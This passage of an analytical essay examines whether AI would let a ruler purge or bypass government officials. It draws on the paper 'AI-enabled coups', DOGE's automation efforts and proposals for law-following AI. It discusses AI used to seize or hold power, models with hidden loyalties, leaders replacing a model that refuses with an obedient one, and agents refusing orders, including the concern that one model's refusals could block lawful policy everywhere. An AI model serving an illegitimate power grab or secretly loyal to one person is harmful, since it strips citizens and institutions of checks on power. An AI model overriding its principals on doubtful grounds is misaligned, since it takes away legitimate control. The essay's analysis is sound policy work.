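Few of these departures were loyalty dismissals, so they are an imperfect guide to how much capacity a government would lose in a purge. People who accept an offer to resign are often close to retirement or have another job waiting. A ruler who removes officials for disloyalty might lose fewer people, but they might include those most willing to report that a plan is failing.

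### The argument that AI removes the restraint

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that even dictators have always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that a leader fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would let a small group take or keep power without them. The paper is mainly about seizing power, but the argument applies to purges too. A leader who no longer needs his officials can dismiss them and lose little, and those who remain know that a refusal will not stop him.

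The restraint this argument describes exists, but it doesn't always hold. Military hospitals and clinics approved only about 300 of almost 2,000 applications for the first federal resignation offer, presumably because they needed the staff. But Stalin and Erdoğan dismissed people even though they needed them.

AI would remove the restraint completely only if it could do the officials' work, it obeyed the leader, he installed it before the government broke down, and nobody left in office could stop him.

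### How much of the work AI can do

A Hanford supervisor reads contractors' reports, compares invoices with the schedule and drafts letters of complaint. Current AI agents can do most of this quickly and cheaply. They cannot walk through a building to see whether a contractor has sealed a tank, and a foreman is less likely to admit a leak to a program than to someone he has known for ten years. The supervisor also signs approvals under authority that the law gives to a federal officer, so a president would still need an official even if he let that official sign whatever the software recommended.

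Albania's government tested this limit in September 2025, when it named an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public tenders. The president's decree made the prime minister, Edi Rama, answerable for it, so a person still held the legal power.

There have been few documented attempts to replace American officials with AI. In May 2025 WIRED reported that a recruiter linked to DOGE was looking for engineers to build AI agents that could free at least 70,000 federal employees for other work within a year. That was about 3 percent of the civilian workforce, and there is no public sign that the project freed that many. Even more modest uses of AI, such as reviewing contracts, can go badly. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE program for choosing which Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel had read only the first few pages of each and valued more than a thousand of them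 at $34 million each, when some were worth only $35,000.

Today's models would make far fewer mistakes like that and could read every contract in full. But whether a hospital can do without a contract depends partly on things its staff know that aren't in the contract.

### Whether it would obey

A leader may expect more obedience from software than from people, because software has no career to protect and no friends in the ministry. But he depends on the people who train and run it. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance shows that a supplier can set limits, although the government could use another supplier.

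A leader also cannot be sure what a model will do in a situation nobody has tested. A comment on the web page for *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping experienced staff to check the results. A leader who has just purged his experienced staff would find that harder, because he and his remaining supporters may not understand the system well enough to check it.

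### How quickly a government could install it

Chatbots are easy to install. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered its chatbot to federal agencies for a dollar. It takes much longer to connect an AI agent to old payment systems, give it authority to act and find out what the written procedures leave out.

Even simple automation can go wrong when it is rushed. Officials told GAO that the list of employees who had accepted the "Fork in the Road" offer included people who had only asked a question or whose email had sent an automatic out-of-office reply. When the Army checked its names, about 550 employees said they had never applied. It is not known whether the language model that DOGE used to sort replies caused these errors.

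The Defense Logistics Agency had more success. It told GAO that automating personnel work had cut manual tasks by 30 percent, though GAO does not say whether this involved AI. The agency still had staff who understood the work. A ruler who wants to automate a ministry before purging it needs help from the officials he plans to dismiss, and they may guess why he is asking. If he purges first, nobody is left to explain the work. He could partly get around this by recording what officials do on their computers for a year or two before the purge.

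### Who could still stop him

Judges can order a government to reinstate fired staff, as two US judges did for probationary employees in 2025. Soldiers or police can refuse to enforce an illegal order, and technicians can cut off the system's power or lock its accounts. These people restrain a leader only if they act together or the leader cannot quickly replace them. At USAID, security officials tried to keep DOGE out of their systems but delayed it only briefly.

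As with informants, AI might cut the number of people a leader needs from thousands to a few dozen, who are much easier to find.

AI can make purges more attractive even if it can't replace every official. The ruler in the earlier example dismissed anyone more than 4.8 percent likely to be disloyal, so he ignored the test that was only 80 percent accurate. If AI made up for half of what he loses by dismissing a loyal official, his threshold would fall to 2.4 percent. He would then use that test, and almost 400,000 loyal people would lose their jobs. But AI might also leave disloyal officials with less work to obstruct. If it also halved the harm they could do, the threshold would stay at 4.8 percent.

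AI is better at drafting and analysis than at nursing or inspecting a nuclear site, so it could make up for the loss of a ministry's lawyers and policy advisers more easily than the loss of its nurses. Those lawyers and advisers are also the officials most likely to tell a minister that his plan is illegal.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson and his co-authors want governments to require that the AI they use follow the law and not be loyal to any individual. They also recommend inspecting models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that a legislature or court could use AI to check the executive. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing agents that refuse to break important laws even when the person in charge orders it. Such an agent in a tax office would refuse to audit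 the leader's critics, as the official Clara did.

A purge can be legal, however. Turkey's emergency decrees had the force of law, and an agent that followed Turkish law in September 2016 would have helped process all 50,875 dismissals in that month's decree. Designers could tell the agent to follow the constitution or human rights treaties instead, but then it would have to settle questions that judges disagree on.

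Others may object that a machine should not overrule an elected leader. The same objection arises in the argument over tenure, but it is stronger here because if one model ran in every ministry, a single legal error could block a lawful policy everywhere at once. Limiting the model's refusals to clear violations, such as forging evidence, and sending doubtful orders to a court would answer much of this objection, but many questionable orders would be carried out while the court considered them.

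Enforcement is difficult in practice because a leader who controls the government's computers can replace a model that refuses with one that does not. A law could prevent him from doing this secretly by requiring agencies to record every instruction and refusal and show the records to outside inspectors. But the inspectors need protection too. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.
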